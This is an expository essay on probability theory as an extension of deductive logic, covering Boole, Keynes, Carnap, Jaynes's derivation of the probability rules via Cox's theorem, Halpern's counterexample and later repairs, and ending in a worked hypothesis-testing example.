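# Probability Theory as an Extension of Formal Logic

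## What logic and probability share, and what it would take to join them

Deductive logic studies which conclusions follow with certainty from which premises. Probability theory is the mathematics of uncertainty; it grew out of games of chance and now underlies insurance and statistics. An argument is either valid or invalid, depending only on its form, while a probability can be any number from 0 to 1. Despite this difference, a long line of mathematicians and philosophers have held that probability theory extends deductive logic. On their view, "these premises make this conclusion credible to degree 0.8" belongs to the same subject as "these premises prove this conclusion", and proof is the case where the degree is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) names De Morgan, Boole, Ramsey, de Finetti and Carnap among those who tied the two closely together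 or regarded their own work on probability as part of logic.

### Propositions, consequence and proof

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". The connectives "not", "and", "or" (which allows both) and "if ... then" build larger propositions out of smaller ones. Classical logic treats these connectives as truth-functional, which means that the truth value of a compound depends entirely on the truth values of the simpler statements in it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Logic*). For example, the truth values of A and B alone determine whether "A and B" is true.

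A truth assignment describes one possible case by making each basic proposition either true or false. Two basic propositions allow four cases, ten allow 1,024, and n allow 2ⁿ.

| Case | A | B | A and B | A or B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | false | false | true |

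The last column shows the material conditional, the "if A then B" of classical logic. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to "not A, or B". This is an odd reading of the English "if", because it makes "if it rains, the match will go ahead" true whenever it doesn't rain. Gottlob Frege, who put the connective at the centre of his logic, denied that it captured the causal link in the ordinary word "if".

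Reading the arrow as "implies" is a worse mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) explains that the truth of A → B depends only on whether A and B are in fact true, whereas A implies B only if B is true under every condition in which A is true. "Paris is in France → lead is denser than water" is true because both halves are true, but Paris being in France does not imply that lead is denser than water.

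A is a logical consequence of X, written X ⊨ A, when A is true in every truth assignment that makes X true. X may be one premise or several. For example, B follows from the premises A and A → B, because both premises are true only when A and B are both true. A ⊨ B holds exactly when A → B is true in every truth assignment.

Derivability is a different idea. A formal system consists of some axioms and some rules for writing down new propositions from old ones. Frege published the first in 1879, and its main rule was modus ponens, which logicians set out with a line between premises and conclusion:

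```
A → B      A
------------
     B
```

Once we have the propositions above the line, we may write down the one below it. A derivation is a finite list in which every entry is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier entries, and X ⊢ A means that there is a derivation of A from the premises in X. For instance, we can derive C from A → B, B → C and A by applying modus ponens twice, first to A and A → B to get B, then to B and B → C to get C. The definition does not involve truth, so we can check a derivation without knowing what the letters stand for.

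So ⊨ concerns cases and ⊢ concerns rules, but in classical logic the two agree, which is not obvious. Soundness is the theorem that whatever one can derive from a set of premises follows from them, and completeness is the converse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves both for a language that also has "for all" and "there is".

One more piece of notation is needed. A sequent is an expression such as X ⊢ A, taken as an object in its own right, and a sequent calculus is a system of rules that lead from sequents to further sequents. The best known of these rules is cut:

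```
X ⊢ A      A, Y ⊢ B
-------------------
     X, Y ⊢ B
```

By the cut rule, if A is derivable from X, and B is derivable from A together with Y, then B is derivable from X together with Y. Cut is a structural rule, meaning a rule about how premises may be added, repeated or chained, whatever the propositions are about. Another structural rule allows the step from X ⊢ A to X, Y ⊢ A, so adding premises never invalidates a deduction. The lecture notes *Logic and Computation* define a proof in a calculus with such rules as a tree of sequents, with axioms at the leaves and the sequent to prove at the root.

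### Probability as weight on cases

The same table of cases supports a theory of probability. Spread a total weight of 1 over the truth assignments, with no negative weights, and let P(A) be the combined weight of the cases in which A is true. Three rules then hold, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes them as the definition of a probability function on propositions:

- P(A) is never below 0.
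- If A is true in every case, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Familiar rules of probability follow from this. Exactly one of A and not A is true in each case, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If B follows from A, every case that counts towards P(A) also counts towards P(B), so P(A) cannot exceed P(B).

The conditional probability P(B|A), the probability of B given A, equals P(A and B)/P(A) when P(A) is above zero. To compute it, one discards the cases in which A is false and scales up the weights of the rest until they again total 1. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(A) gives the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). The probabilities in a problem usually all depend on some set of premises, which many writers call the background information and include explicitly, as in P(A|I). This notation mirrors that of logic, except that the premises appear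 to the right of the bar instead of to the left of the turnstile.

Deduction reappears when probabilities are 0 or 1. Suppose P(A) = 1 and P(A → B) = 1. The first equation leaves no weight on cases 3 and 4 of the table, and the second leaves none on case 2. All the weight is therefore on case 1, so P(B) = 1, which is modus ponens. The same reasoning applies to any valid argument with finitely many premises. If each premise has probability 1, all the weight is on cases where every premise is true, and the conclusion is true in all of those cases. If a conclusion does not follow, however, some truth assignment makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Putting all the weight on that assignment gives the premises probability 1 and the conclusion probability 0. In 1983 the logician Hugues Leblanc defined an argument as valid when every probability function that gives its premises probability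 1 also gives its conclusion probability 1. The arguments that are valid under this definition are exactly those that are valid in classical logic.

If X ⊨ A, then P(A|X) = 1 for every probability function P with P(X) > 0. But P(A|X) = 1 for one particular P does not show that A follows from X, because that P may assign zero probability to a possible case in which X is true and A is false.

The result is also easy to overstate, because two of the three rules already rely on the logical notion of consequence when they mention what is true in every case or what cannot be true together. Deduction is recovered at probabilities 0 and 1 partly because the rules assume it. Ernest Adams, a philosopher whose work is central to probability logic, concluded that probability theory presupposes classical logic.

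### Why a probability is not a truth value

If truth is probability 1 and falsity probability 0, one might expect the numbers in between to be intermediate truth values, with connectives that work on them as they work on "true" and "false". Two coins are enough to refute this. Let A be "the first fair coin lands heads", and try three choices of B:

| B | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A or B) | P(B given A) |
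|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first coin lands tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The second fair coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The first coin lands tail side down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The inputs are the same in every row, but the outputs differ. More generally, suppose cases 1 and 4 of the truth table each have probability w, and cases 2 and 3 each have probability 0.5 − w. Then A and B each have probability 0.5, and P(A and B) is w, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It cannot exceed P(A), because A follows from "A and B". P(A and B) is therefore not a function of P(A) and P(B). Only for "not" does the input's probability still determine the output's, since P(not A) is always 1 − P(A).

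Reichenbach and Leblanc nevertheless read probabilities as generalized truth values. Tarski and Adams rejected that reading for the reason just given, and they seem plainly right, at least if a truth value is something that connectives can operate on. Probabilities also require many more numbers. Ten truth values determine the truth value of every compound of ten basic propositions, but determining the probability of every compound takes 1,023 independent numbers, one for each of the 1,024 truth assignments, minus one because the probabilities must sum to 1.

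Probability is not truth-functional, but how much this weakens the idea of probability as logic depends on whether one compares probability with truth or with consequence. Truth is a property of a single proposition, while consequence is a relation between propositions. Consequence is not truth-functional either, since the truth values of "Paris is in France" and "lead is denser than water" do not determine whether one implies the other. If probability resembles consequence rather than truth, there is no reason to expect it to be truth-functional. Historically, the subject moved roughly in this direction.

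### Boole, Keynes and Carnap

George Boole, in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), set out to make logic a calculus and then to found probability on it. He argued that to compute how the probability of one event depends on the probabilities of others, one must first express that event as a logical combination of them. He defined probability as "expectation founded upon partial knowledge", and he proposed to attach the number to the proposition that an event occurs instead of to the event. His general goal was to find the probability of any event, given the probabilities of any other events, simple or compound.

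The coins show that the data may not determine an answer, which is a difficulty for that goal. Boole dealt with this by adding a principle. He argued that if someone knows only that one event has probability p and another has probability q, the mind regards them as independent, so the probability of both is pq. For two propositions with probability 0.5, this gives 0.25, which is right for the middle row of the coin table and wrong for the other two. Boole could fairly reply that we know of a connection in those two rows, and that his principle requires us to use any connection stated in the data or implied by it. But when we know nothing about the connection, the 0.25 comes from the principle, not the data.

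In *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of his treatise on the subject, John Maynard Keynes (1921) redefined probability as a relation between premises and conclusion. He wrote that calling b probable without naming the evidence is as useless as saying "b is equal". An opinion that was probable on the old evidence is still probable relative to that evidence, even after new facts count against it. Which premises a person has is subjective, but what those premises support, and how strongly, is objective. C. D. Broad (1922), who largely agreed, summarized Keynes's probability in a review as a "relation between propositions" comparable to implication, except that belief in the premise may justify only a weaker belief in the conclusion.

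Keynes also saw two places where the comparison fails. From "a implies b" and "a is true" we may conclude b and then forget about a, but if a only makes b probable, we can never drop a. And if a makes b probable, it does not follow that a and c together do, whereas in deduction an extra premise never invalidates a conclusion. For example, if a fair die shows an even number, the probability that it exceeds 3 is 2/3, since 4 and 6 qualify out of 2, 4 and 6. If we add the premise that the result is below 4, only 2 remains, so the probability falls to 0.

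Keynes did not define the probability relation because he thought it too basic to analyse. He also complained that mathematicians had often confined the word "probability" to the limited class of cases that suit algebra. The lack of a definition left his theory open to criticism. Frank Ramsey began *Truth and Probability* by examining that theory before developing his own. He noted that, under Keynes's theory, two people with the same evidence and different degrees of belief cannot both be right.

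Rudolf Carnap tried to explain what the relation consists of. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the paper that announced his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described entailment as the inclusion of one set of possible cases in another, so that every case that makes the evidence true also makes the hypothesis true. A degree of confirmation of 3/4 then means that the hypothesis is true in three quarters, by weight, of the cases where the evidence is true. This is a clear sense in which probability could be partial entailment, but it requires weights that the general rules of probability do not provide. Carnap pointed out that, except in special cases where the answer is 0 or 1, those rules only turn some probabilities into others, and he judged them "quite useless for application" until someone adds more.

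### Three questions for any attempt

Keynes and Carnap placed the uncertainty in the step from premises to conclusion. It can also lie in the premises, with the step remaining deductive. The argument from "if it rains I will get wet" and "it will rain" to "I will get wet" is valid, but if the forecast is doubtful, so is the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first approach inductive logic and reserves the name "probability logic" for the second. Both are attempts to join logic and probability, and the same questions apply to them.

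A system that contains deductive logic should at least agree with classical consequence (⊨) at the values 0 and 1. This agreement is more impressive if it follows from rules that were written without assuming classical consequence.

One test of a system that joins logic and probability is whether it has rules for deriving conclusions from premises. In logic, modus ponens uses only two lines of a derivation, "A" and "if A then B", whatever the other lines are. Probability rules often need more information. If P(A) = P(B) = 0.5, a rule for "and" can give only a range for P(A and B), from 0 to 0.5, unless it also uses P(B|A) or an assumption such as Boole's that A and B are independent. A rule for adding premises must also allow a new premise to lower the probability of a conclusion, as learning that a die roll is odd lowers the probability of a six.

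Probability theory may not be able to express everything that logic can. In a logical language, any statement can be negated or placed inside a larger "if", and in richer languages one can also make statements about all numbers or some swan. It is far from clear that "B given A" can be used in any of these ways. The bar in P(B|A) is not a connective with a column in the truth table, and the material conditional cannot replace it. In the middle row of the coin table, P(B|A) is 0.5, while P(A → B) is 0.75.

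## Jaynes's derivation of the probability rules from requirements on reasoning

Carnap pointed out that the rules of probability only let us calculate probabilities from other probabilities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995) addressed the more basic question of why degrees of credibility should obey those rules. In *Probability Theory*, he argued that anyone who represents credibility by numbers and wants to reason consistently must use the rules of probability or something equivalent to them. The mathematical core of his argument is Cox's theorem, which comes from a 1946 paper by another physicist, Richard Cox. Jaynes left the book unfinished when he died in 1998, and Larry Bretthorst edited it for publication in 2003.

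### The policeman and the syllogisms

Jaynes opens with the example of a policeman on a dark, empty street who hears a burglar alarm and sees a jewellery shop with a broken window. A man in a mask crawls out through the window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman concludes at once that the man is dishonest, although this does not follow logically from what he has seen. The man might own the shop. Perhaps he was coming home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and he is only protecting his property.

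Jaynes listed five patterns of reasoning to compare this kind of reasoning with deduction. He called the first two, which go back to Aristotle, strong syllogisms. The other three are weak syllogisms, which he took from the mathematician George Pólya.

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| If A then B; A is true | B is true |
| If A then B; B is false | A is false |
| If A then B; B is true | A becomes more plausible |
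| If A then B; A is false | B becomes less plausible |
| If A is true, B becomes more plausible; B is true | A becomes more plausible |

Let A be "it will start to rain by 10 a.m. at the latest" and B "the sky will become cloudy before 10 a.m." Clouds at 9:45 make A more plausible without proving it, which is the third pattern. The "if" in "if A, then B" is logical, not causal, since rain at 10 does not cause clouds at 9:45.

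The policeman's reasoning follows the last pattern, which looks weak in the abstract, yet his conclusion is nearly certain. Jaynes explained this by policemen's past experience. If they met masked men climbing out of shop windows several times a night, and every one turned out innocent, they would soon learn to ignore them. A theory of plausible reasoning must therefore describe how much evidence changes the plausibility of a conclusion, as well as whether it raises or lowers it, and must take background information into account.

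### The robot and its requirements

Jaynes did not want to describe how people actually think, with all their inconsistencies. He imagined a robot instead, whose designers may give it any rules of reasoning they like, and asked which rules they should choose. The robot considers only propositions that are definitely true or false. Let (A|I) be the plausibility that it assigns to A on background information I. At this stage a plausibility is just a number, and whether it behaves like a probability remains to be proved. Jaynes called his requirements "desiderata", because they are goals for the design and do not assert that anything is true:

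- 1. Plausibilities are real numbers. A greater plausibility gets a greater number, and a tiny change in plausibility is a tiny change in the number.
- 2. The robot's reasoning goes in the same direction as common sense. Suppose that new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A as it was. Then "A and B" must not become less plausible, and "not A" must become less plausible.
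- 3a. If the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way gives the same result.
- 3b. The robot takes into account all the relevant evidence it has.
- 3c. The robot assigns the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same.

Jaynes derived the rules from requirements 1, 2 and 3a. Requirements 3b and 3c matter when the robot needs initial probabilities, which is the problem of priors. He also assumed throughout that logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible.

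Jaynes thought requirement 1 was practically unavoidable, because the robot must store its plausibilities in some physical quantity such as a voltage. This argument is weak, since a machine can store two voltages as easily as one. Critics have attacked this requirement more than any other.

### The rule for "and"

To decide whether A and B are both true, the robot can first decide whether B is true and then, accepting B, decide whether A is. Jaynes therefore took the plausibility of "A and B" to be some function F of the plausibilities at these two steps:

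```
(A and B|I) = F(x, y),   where x = (B|I) and y = (A|B and I)
```

The plausibility (AB|I) cannot be a function of (A|I) and (B|I) alone, as the coins showed. In Jaynes's own example, you would not be surprised if the next person you met had a blue left eye, or if they had a brown right eye, but hardly anyone has both.

The engineer Myron Tribus examined eleven possibilities for what F could depend on and reported that only two survive, the one above and its mirror image with A and B exchanged. Van Horn (2003) repeated the exercise in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, a guide to Cox's theorem, but was left with four candidates. Van Horn chose F(x, y) because it is the simplest and the other three only add arguments to it.

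Now take three propositions, and let x = (C|I), y = (B|C and I) and z = (A|B and C and I). The robot can treat "B and C" as a single proposition with plausibility F(x, y) and then bring in A, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Or it can treat "A and B" as a single proposition, whose plausibility given C is F(y, z), and combine that with C. By requirement 3a the results must agree:

```
F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))
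```

This is the associativity equation, which mathematicians have studied since 1826. It excludes many functions that might seem reasonable, such as the average of the two inputs. With x = 0.2, y = 0.2 and z = 1, averaging gives 0.6 on the left side and 0.4 on the right. Multiplication satisfies the equation because (xy)z = x(yz). Cox showed that if F is smooth and increasing, it must be multiplication on some scale.

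Jaynes gave a proof published by Cox in 1961. Let u = F(x, y) and v = F(y, z), so that the equation becomes F(u, z) = F(x, v). Let F₁ and F₂ be the partial derivatives of F with respect to its first and second arguments, and let G = F₂/F₁.

1. Differentiate F(x, v) = F(u, z) with respect to x and with respect to y, and divide the second result by the first. This gives G(x, v)F₁(y, z) = G(x, y). Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives G(x, v)F₂(y, z) = G(x, y)G(y, z).
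2. The two left-hand sides are the rates at which one quantity, the integral of G(x, v) over v, changes with y and with z. Hence the derivative of the first with respect to z equals the derivative of the second with respect to y. The first equals G(x, y), which does not involve z, so both derivatives are zero. It follows that G(x, y)G(y, z) does not depend on y.
3. That is possible only if G(x, y) = rH(x)/H(y) for some function H and some constant r, so that H(y) cancels in the product.
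4. Substituting this into step 1 gives F₁(y, z) = H(v)/H(y) and F₂(y, z) = rH(v)/H(z), which together mean that dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + r dz/H(z).
5. Integrate, and let w be the exponential of the integral of 1/H. Then w(v) = w(y)w(z)ʳ. The associativity equation now holds only if r² = r, and since r is positive, r = 1.

The result is w(F(x, y)) = w(x)w(y), or, in terms of propositions,

```
w(A and B|I) = w(B|I) × w(A|B and I)
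```

This is the product rule, although the scale w is still largely arbitrary. If the robot stored the logarithms of probabilities, for instance, F would be addition, and w would be the exponential function, which turns addition back into multiplication. The mathematician János Aczél reached the same conclusion in an eleven-page proof that doesn't assume F is differentiable.

The product rule also constrains the values that represent certainty and impossibility. If A is certain, "A and B" is equivalent to B, so w(B|I) must equal w(A|I) × w(B|I) for every B, which means certainty has the value 1. By a similar argument, impossibility has the value 0 or infinity. Jaynes chose 0 without loss of generality, because if w assigns infinity to impossibility, 1/w assigns it 0 and also satisfies the product rule.

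### The rule for "not"

The plausibility of "not A" must depend on that of A, so Jaynes introduced a decreasing function S with w(not A|I) = S(w(A|I)). Negating twice brings back A, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions have that property, but S must also fit the product rule. Writing x for w(A|I) and y for w(B|I), we can compute the value of "A and B" by starting from A,

```
w(A and B|I) = x × S(w(A and not B|I)/x)
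```

or by starting from B, with the letters exchanged. Now choose A and B so that at least one of them must be true. Then "A and not B" is equivalent to "not B", whose value is S(y), and "B and not A" is equivalent to "not A", whose value is S(x). The two computations agree only if

```
x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y)
```

The solutions are S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m), where m is any positive number. So the m-th powers of w(A|I) and w(not A|I) add up to 1. Since the m-th power of w obeys the product rule if w does, we can call that power p and forget about m:

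```
p(A and B|I) = p(B|I) × p(A|B and I)
p(A|I) + p(not A|I) = 1
```

These are the standard rules of probability, and Jaynes derives them without distributing weight over cases. The rule for "or" follows from them because "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false. No other rules are needed, since "and" and "not" are enough to build every truth-functional compound.

The robot could still store any increasing function of p in place of p. Jaynes compared p with the Kelvin scale, which physicists prefer because the laws of thermodynamics are simplest on it. He meant the derivation only to show that any real-number rules with different content violate one of the requirements. It does not show that the requirements are compatible with each other. Van Horn filled that gap by noting that ordinary set-based probability theory satisfies them all.

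Since "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", we can write the product rule in two orders. Equating them gives Bayes's rule:

```
p(A|B and I) = p(A|I) × p(B|A and I) / p(B|I)
```

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) presents this rule as a direct consequence of consistency, but its derivation takes the product rule as an intuitive requirement. The product rule is the part that Cox and Jaynes worked to derive.

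### The syllogisms with numbers

Suppose rain implies clouds and, given the robot's background information, p(rain) = 0.3 and p(clouds) = 0.5. Then rain with clouds has probability 0.3, clouds without rain 0.2, and neither 0.5.

| The robot learns | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.3/0.3 | Clouds are certain |
| There are no clouds | 0/0.5 | Rain is impossible |
| There are clouds | 0.3 × 1/0.5 | Rain rises from 0.3 to 0.6 |
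| It does not rain | 0.2/0.7 | Clouds fall from 0.5 to about 0.29 |

The first two rows are the strong syllogisms and the last two are weak ones. In the policeman's case, Bayes's rule also gives the size of the change in probability. Evidence B can greatly raise the probability of A only if B was very improbable beforehand. Suppose one man in a thousand on that street is a burglar, and that a burglar is seen in such a scene one time in ten and an honest man one time in a million. The probability that the man is a burglar is then about 99%. If honest men were seen in such scenes one time in a hundred, as in the imagined town where policemen ignore them, the probability would be about 1%.

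Cox and Jaynes assumed classical logic and derived only the arithmetic of probability. Jaynes's derivation relies on logical equivalence from the start, and Van Horn explicitly listed agreement with the propositional calculus among his requirements. He required equivalent propositions to have equal plausibility and a proposition that is true in every case to have the highest plausibility.

### Halpern's twelve cases

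Solving the associativity equation requires it to hold for all numbers x, y and z in some range. But the argument for the equation covers only triples that occur as successive plausibilities in some chain of propositions. With finitely many cases and one fixed assignment of plausibilities, only finitely many triples occur. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that this gap matters with an example of twelve cases in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999).

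The cases form four groups of three, and each case has a weight. For each group, F takes two inputs. The first is the plausibility that one of the first two cases holds, given that one of the three does. The second is the plausibility that the first case holds, given that one of the first two does. The output of F must be the plausibility that the first case holds, given that one of the three does.

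| Group | Weights | What F must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (times 10⁴) | F(11/19, 5/11) = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (times 10⁸) | F(11/19, 3/11) = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (times 10¹⁸) | F(5/19, 3/5) = (3 − δ)/19 |

In the first three groups every plausibility is a ratio of weights. In the fourth, Halpern shifted a tiny amount δ from the first case to the second whenever the evidence leaves all three cases open, but not when it leaves only the first two. When x = 11/19, y = 5/11 and z = 3/5 in the associativity equation, F(F(x, y), z) is (3 − δ)/19 by the second and fourth rows, while F(x, F(y, z)) is 3/19 by the first and third.

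So no associative F fits these plausibilities, and no change of scale turns them into probabilities. Halpern proved that they nevertheless meet the conditions Jaynes and others stated. F can be infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing wherever its inputs are above zero, and S(x) is 1 − x. For any fixed evidence, the plausibilities add up to 1 in the ordinary way. They differ from probabilities only in how the values for different evidence are related, and the difference can be as small as one likes.

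The mathematician J. B. Paris had already seen the difficulty. In 1994 he gave a rigorous proof that adds an assumption. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of propositions must have successive plausibilities arbitrarily close to them. This density assumption excludes Halpern's example, along with every other finite set of propositions, and Paris did not find it appealing. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, complained that with such an assumption the theorem does not cover even the roll of two dice.

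In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdrew his charge that Cox had overlooked the gap. As Paul Snow pointed out, Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes that the associativity equation holds for all x, y and z. Halpern thought this made the theorem less convincing, if anything. An associative function with continuous second derivatives is already multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with plausibility, so assuming associativity outright means assuming most of the product rule. Cox also needed the equation for S to hold for all numbers, which seems even less natural.

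### Repairs

A better reply is that the robot must use the same F for every problem. Take an urn with 19 balls, of which 5 are red and 3 of the red ones have a mark. If the robot has no reason to favour any ball, it gives 5/19 to "the ball is red", 3/5 to "it has a mark" given that it is red, and 3/19 to both together. So F(5/19, 3/5) must be 3/19 here, but Halpern's fourth group requires it to be slightly smaller, and one function cannot have both values.

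Halpern proved a version of the theorem on this basis. Each problem can be finite, provided that there are infinitely many of them and that their plausibilities together satisfy the density assumption. He granted that this seemed consistent with the philosophy of both Cox and Jaynes. Van Horn made the same idea a requirement under the name of universality, and added that information can vary even when the propositions stay the same. The plausibility that a certain radioactive atom will decay within an hour depends on the half-life, which could turn out to be any of a continuum of values. Another of Van Horn's examples is a point about which we know only that it lies on the perimeter of a right triangle. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should increase smoothly as the triangle gets taller. (Van Horn has it approach certainty, but if it is proportional to length it approaches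 one half, because the sloping side grows too.)

Halpern remained unpersuaded because all these versions of the theorem exclude a notion of belief with only finitely many grades, such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely". Van Horn replied that a logic that worked in only one domain would be of little value. The two wanted different things from the theorem. Van Horn seems to be right for Jaynes's purpose, which was to find general rules of inference rather than to justify probability within one small problem. But someone who has one small problem and doesn't need rules that apply elsewhere gets less from the theorem than Jaynes promised.

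Terenin and Draper replaced density with an axiom about repetition. It requires that if the theory can handle an experiment, it can also handle two runs of the experiment side by side, with F combining the plausibilities of their results. For example, as the number of throws of a die grows, the plausibility that all of them are sixes falls towards impossibility, and the plausibility that at least one is not a six rises towards certainty. Even a single die therefore generates the values that the proof needs. The axiom assumes that the runs are independent, which is a substantive assumption but a much more familiar one than density. Terenin and Draper noted that repeated events are central to the rival frequentist interpretation, which treats probabilities as long-run frequencies. Together with an axiom of continuity, their approach also extends the sum rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive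 propositions, unlike Jaynes's version.

Dupré and Tipler (2006), in *The Cox Theorem*, wanted to avoid assuming continuity because propositions consist of finitely many symbols and so do not form a continuum. They assigned plausible values to unknown quantities in general. A proposition then corresponds to an unknown number that is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and its plausibility is the plausible value of that number. Their main axiom is that a change of units rescales plausible values in proportion, so that F(cx, y) = cF(x, y). If B is certain, "A and B" is as plausible as A given B, so F(1, y) = y, and F(x, y) = xy follows in one step. Halpern's F violates the axiom. The axiom assumes more about the numbers than Jaynes did, because it gives ratios of plausibilities a meaning from the outset, whereas he assumed only that a greater number stands for a greater plausibility.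 Dupré and Tipler were hoping for a trivial proof, and Terenin and Draper remarked that the theorem does become trivial to prove under this assumption.

Other repairs to the derivation change its setting. According to Terenin and Draper's survey, Kevin Knuth and John Skilling start from the symmetries of a lattice, a structure that orders propositions by implication, and their version applies to finite domains. Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin assume that one can always split a problem's propositions into finer ones. In 2017, Van Horn published a different derivation that starts from properties of logical consequence.

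People who apply the theorem do not always mention such conditions. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies it to a debate about legal proof. One school holds that courts compare the plausibility of the prosecution's and the defence's explanations, and do not calculate probabilities. The paper argues that, by Cox's theorem, plausibilities that satisfy basic coherence requirements can be mapped to probabilities, so the comparison becomes a ratio of two probabilities given the evidence. But a trial with a handful of competing explanations is a finite problem, so the argument works only if the court's way of weighing plausibility must also cover all other cases, or if one of the other repairs applies.

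### One number, and two truth values

The function F(x, y) = min(x, y) is associative and continuous, but no change of scale turns it into multiplication. The proofs exclude it by requiring F to be strictly increasing. In stating requirement 2, Jaynes asked only that "A and B" should not become less plausible when A becomes more plausible, but in the derivation he asked that it should become more plausible unless one of the steps is impossible. Many people find this stronger requirement intuitive, but Van Horn acknowledged that some do not, and the theorem fails without it.

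*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) sets out axioms in Cox's style in which F need not be strictly increasing. It claims that taking F to be the minimum gives possibility theory, in which "A or B" is exactly as possible as the more possible of the two. But the same axioms make the value of "not A" a function of the value of A, and this function is its own inverse and exchanges 0 and 1. Since "A or not A" has value 1, either A or "not A" must have value 1 and the other must have value 0, so every proposition has value 0 or 1. Possibility theory needs two numbers for each proposition, as Didier Dubois and Henri Prade stressed in their book on the theory, and this conflicts with requirement 1.

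Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions, defended using two numbers on other grounds. He argued that how much someone believes A does not reveal how much they doubt it, and that someone without evidence should be able to do neither. His example is whether there is life in orbit around Sirius. If someone who knows nothing assigns equal probabilities, life gets 1/2 when the possibilities are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 when they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets".

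Van Horn, perhaps following a suggestion by Jaynes, replied that the two lists express different information. The second is appropriate only for someone who knows that there can be no life without planets. If the four combinations of life or no life with planets or no planets are equally probable, life has probability 1/2. Ruling out life without planets lowers this to 1/3, as it should, because it removes one of the two cases in which there is life.

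The reply removes the inconsistency but does not answer Shafer's main point. A probability of 1/2 can come from a large amount of evenly balanced evidence or from none at all, and the number does not show which. A Bayesian can express the difference in other ways, such as by how far new evidence would move the probability. This is a reason to think that one number can be enough but does not prove that it must be. Van Horn also argued that single numbers are simpler and allow the familiar rule of maximizing expected utility, but he conceded that whether one number is enough is perhaps the most important disagreement about the theorem. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) calls modern probability the best available tool for quantified inductive reasoning but notes that no formalization of such reasoning is universally accepted.

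According to Terenin and Draper, the philosopher Mark Colyvan objected that the theorem requires the law of excluded middle, by which "A or not A" is always true, and can fail where the underlying logic is not classical. In intuitionistic logic, for instance, "not not A" does not generally imply A, so there is no longer a reason to require S(S(x)) = x. Jaynes had restricted the robot from the start to propositions that are definitely true or false. It may consider "Beethoven and Berlioz never met", but not "Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than that of Berlioz". Van Horn proposed replacing a vague statement such as "Jim is tall" with a definite one such as "Mary said that Jim is tall", from which the robot can draw conclusions about Jim's height. Colyvan's objection is compatible with the claim that probability extends classical logic, but it counts against the larger claim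 that probability is the only rational way to handle uncertainty of every kind.

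## Jaynes's statistics as inference from stated premises

Jaynes thought that the product and sum rules, applied to clearly stated premises, were enough to draw conclusions from data. This set him against the statistics of his day, which he called orthodox and which defined a probability as a frequency in repeated trials. On that view, data can have probabilities because one can imagine collecting them again, but a hypothesis is either true or false and has none. For Jaynes, a hypothesis such as "this box came from the faulty machine" can have a probability, like any other proposition. Someone who cannot see the box's label is uncertain whether the hypothesis is true, and its probability expresses how strongly that person's information supports it.

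*Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), the chapter of his book that puts this into practice, writes the probability of a hypothesis H as P(H|D and X), where D is the data and X is everything else the robot knows. The prior is P(H|X). The word "prior" does not refer to time, so anything relevant that a scientist learns after collecting the data but before analysing them still belongs to X.

### A box from one of eleven machines

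A factory has eleven machines. Ten of them make one bad part in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. Each machine's output is in its own unlabelled box. We pick a box and test some of its parts to find out whether it came from the eleventh machine. Let A be the proposition that the box came from the eleventh machine, and B the proposition that it came from one of the other ten.

It is convenient to work with the odds on A, which are P(A) divided by P(not A). If we write Bayes's rule once for A and once for "not A" and divide, the probability of the data cancels:

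```
odds on A given D and X = odds on A given X × P(D|A and X) / P(D|not A and X)
```

Jaynes took the base-10 logarithm of the odds on A, multiplied it by ten and called the result the evidence for A, in decibels. This is useful because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Even odds are 0 decibels, 10 to 1 is 10 decibels and 100 to 1 is 20. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had used the same quantity in their wartime codebreaking.

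With eleven boxes and no reason to favour any of them, A has probability 1/11. The odds are 1 to 10, so the evidence starts at −10 decibels. A bad part is twice as probable under A as under B (1/3 against 1/6), which adds 3 decibels. A good part is 0.8 times as probable (2/3 against 5/6), which subtracts about 1. If the box is so large that removing a few parts makes no difference, then

```
evidence for A = −10 + 3 × (number of bad parts) − (number of good parts)
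```

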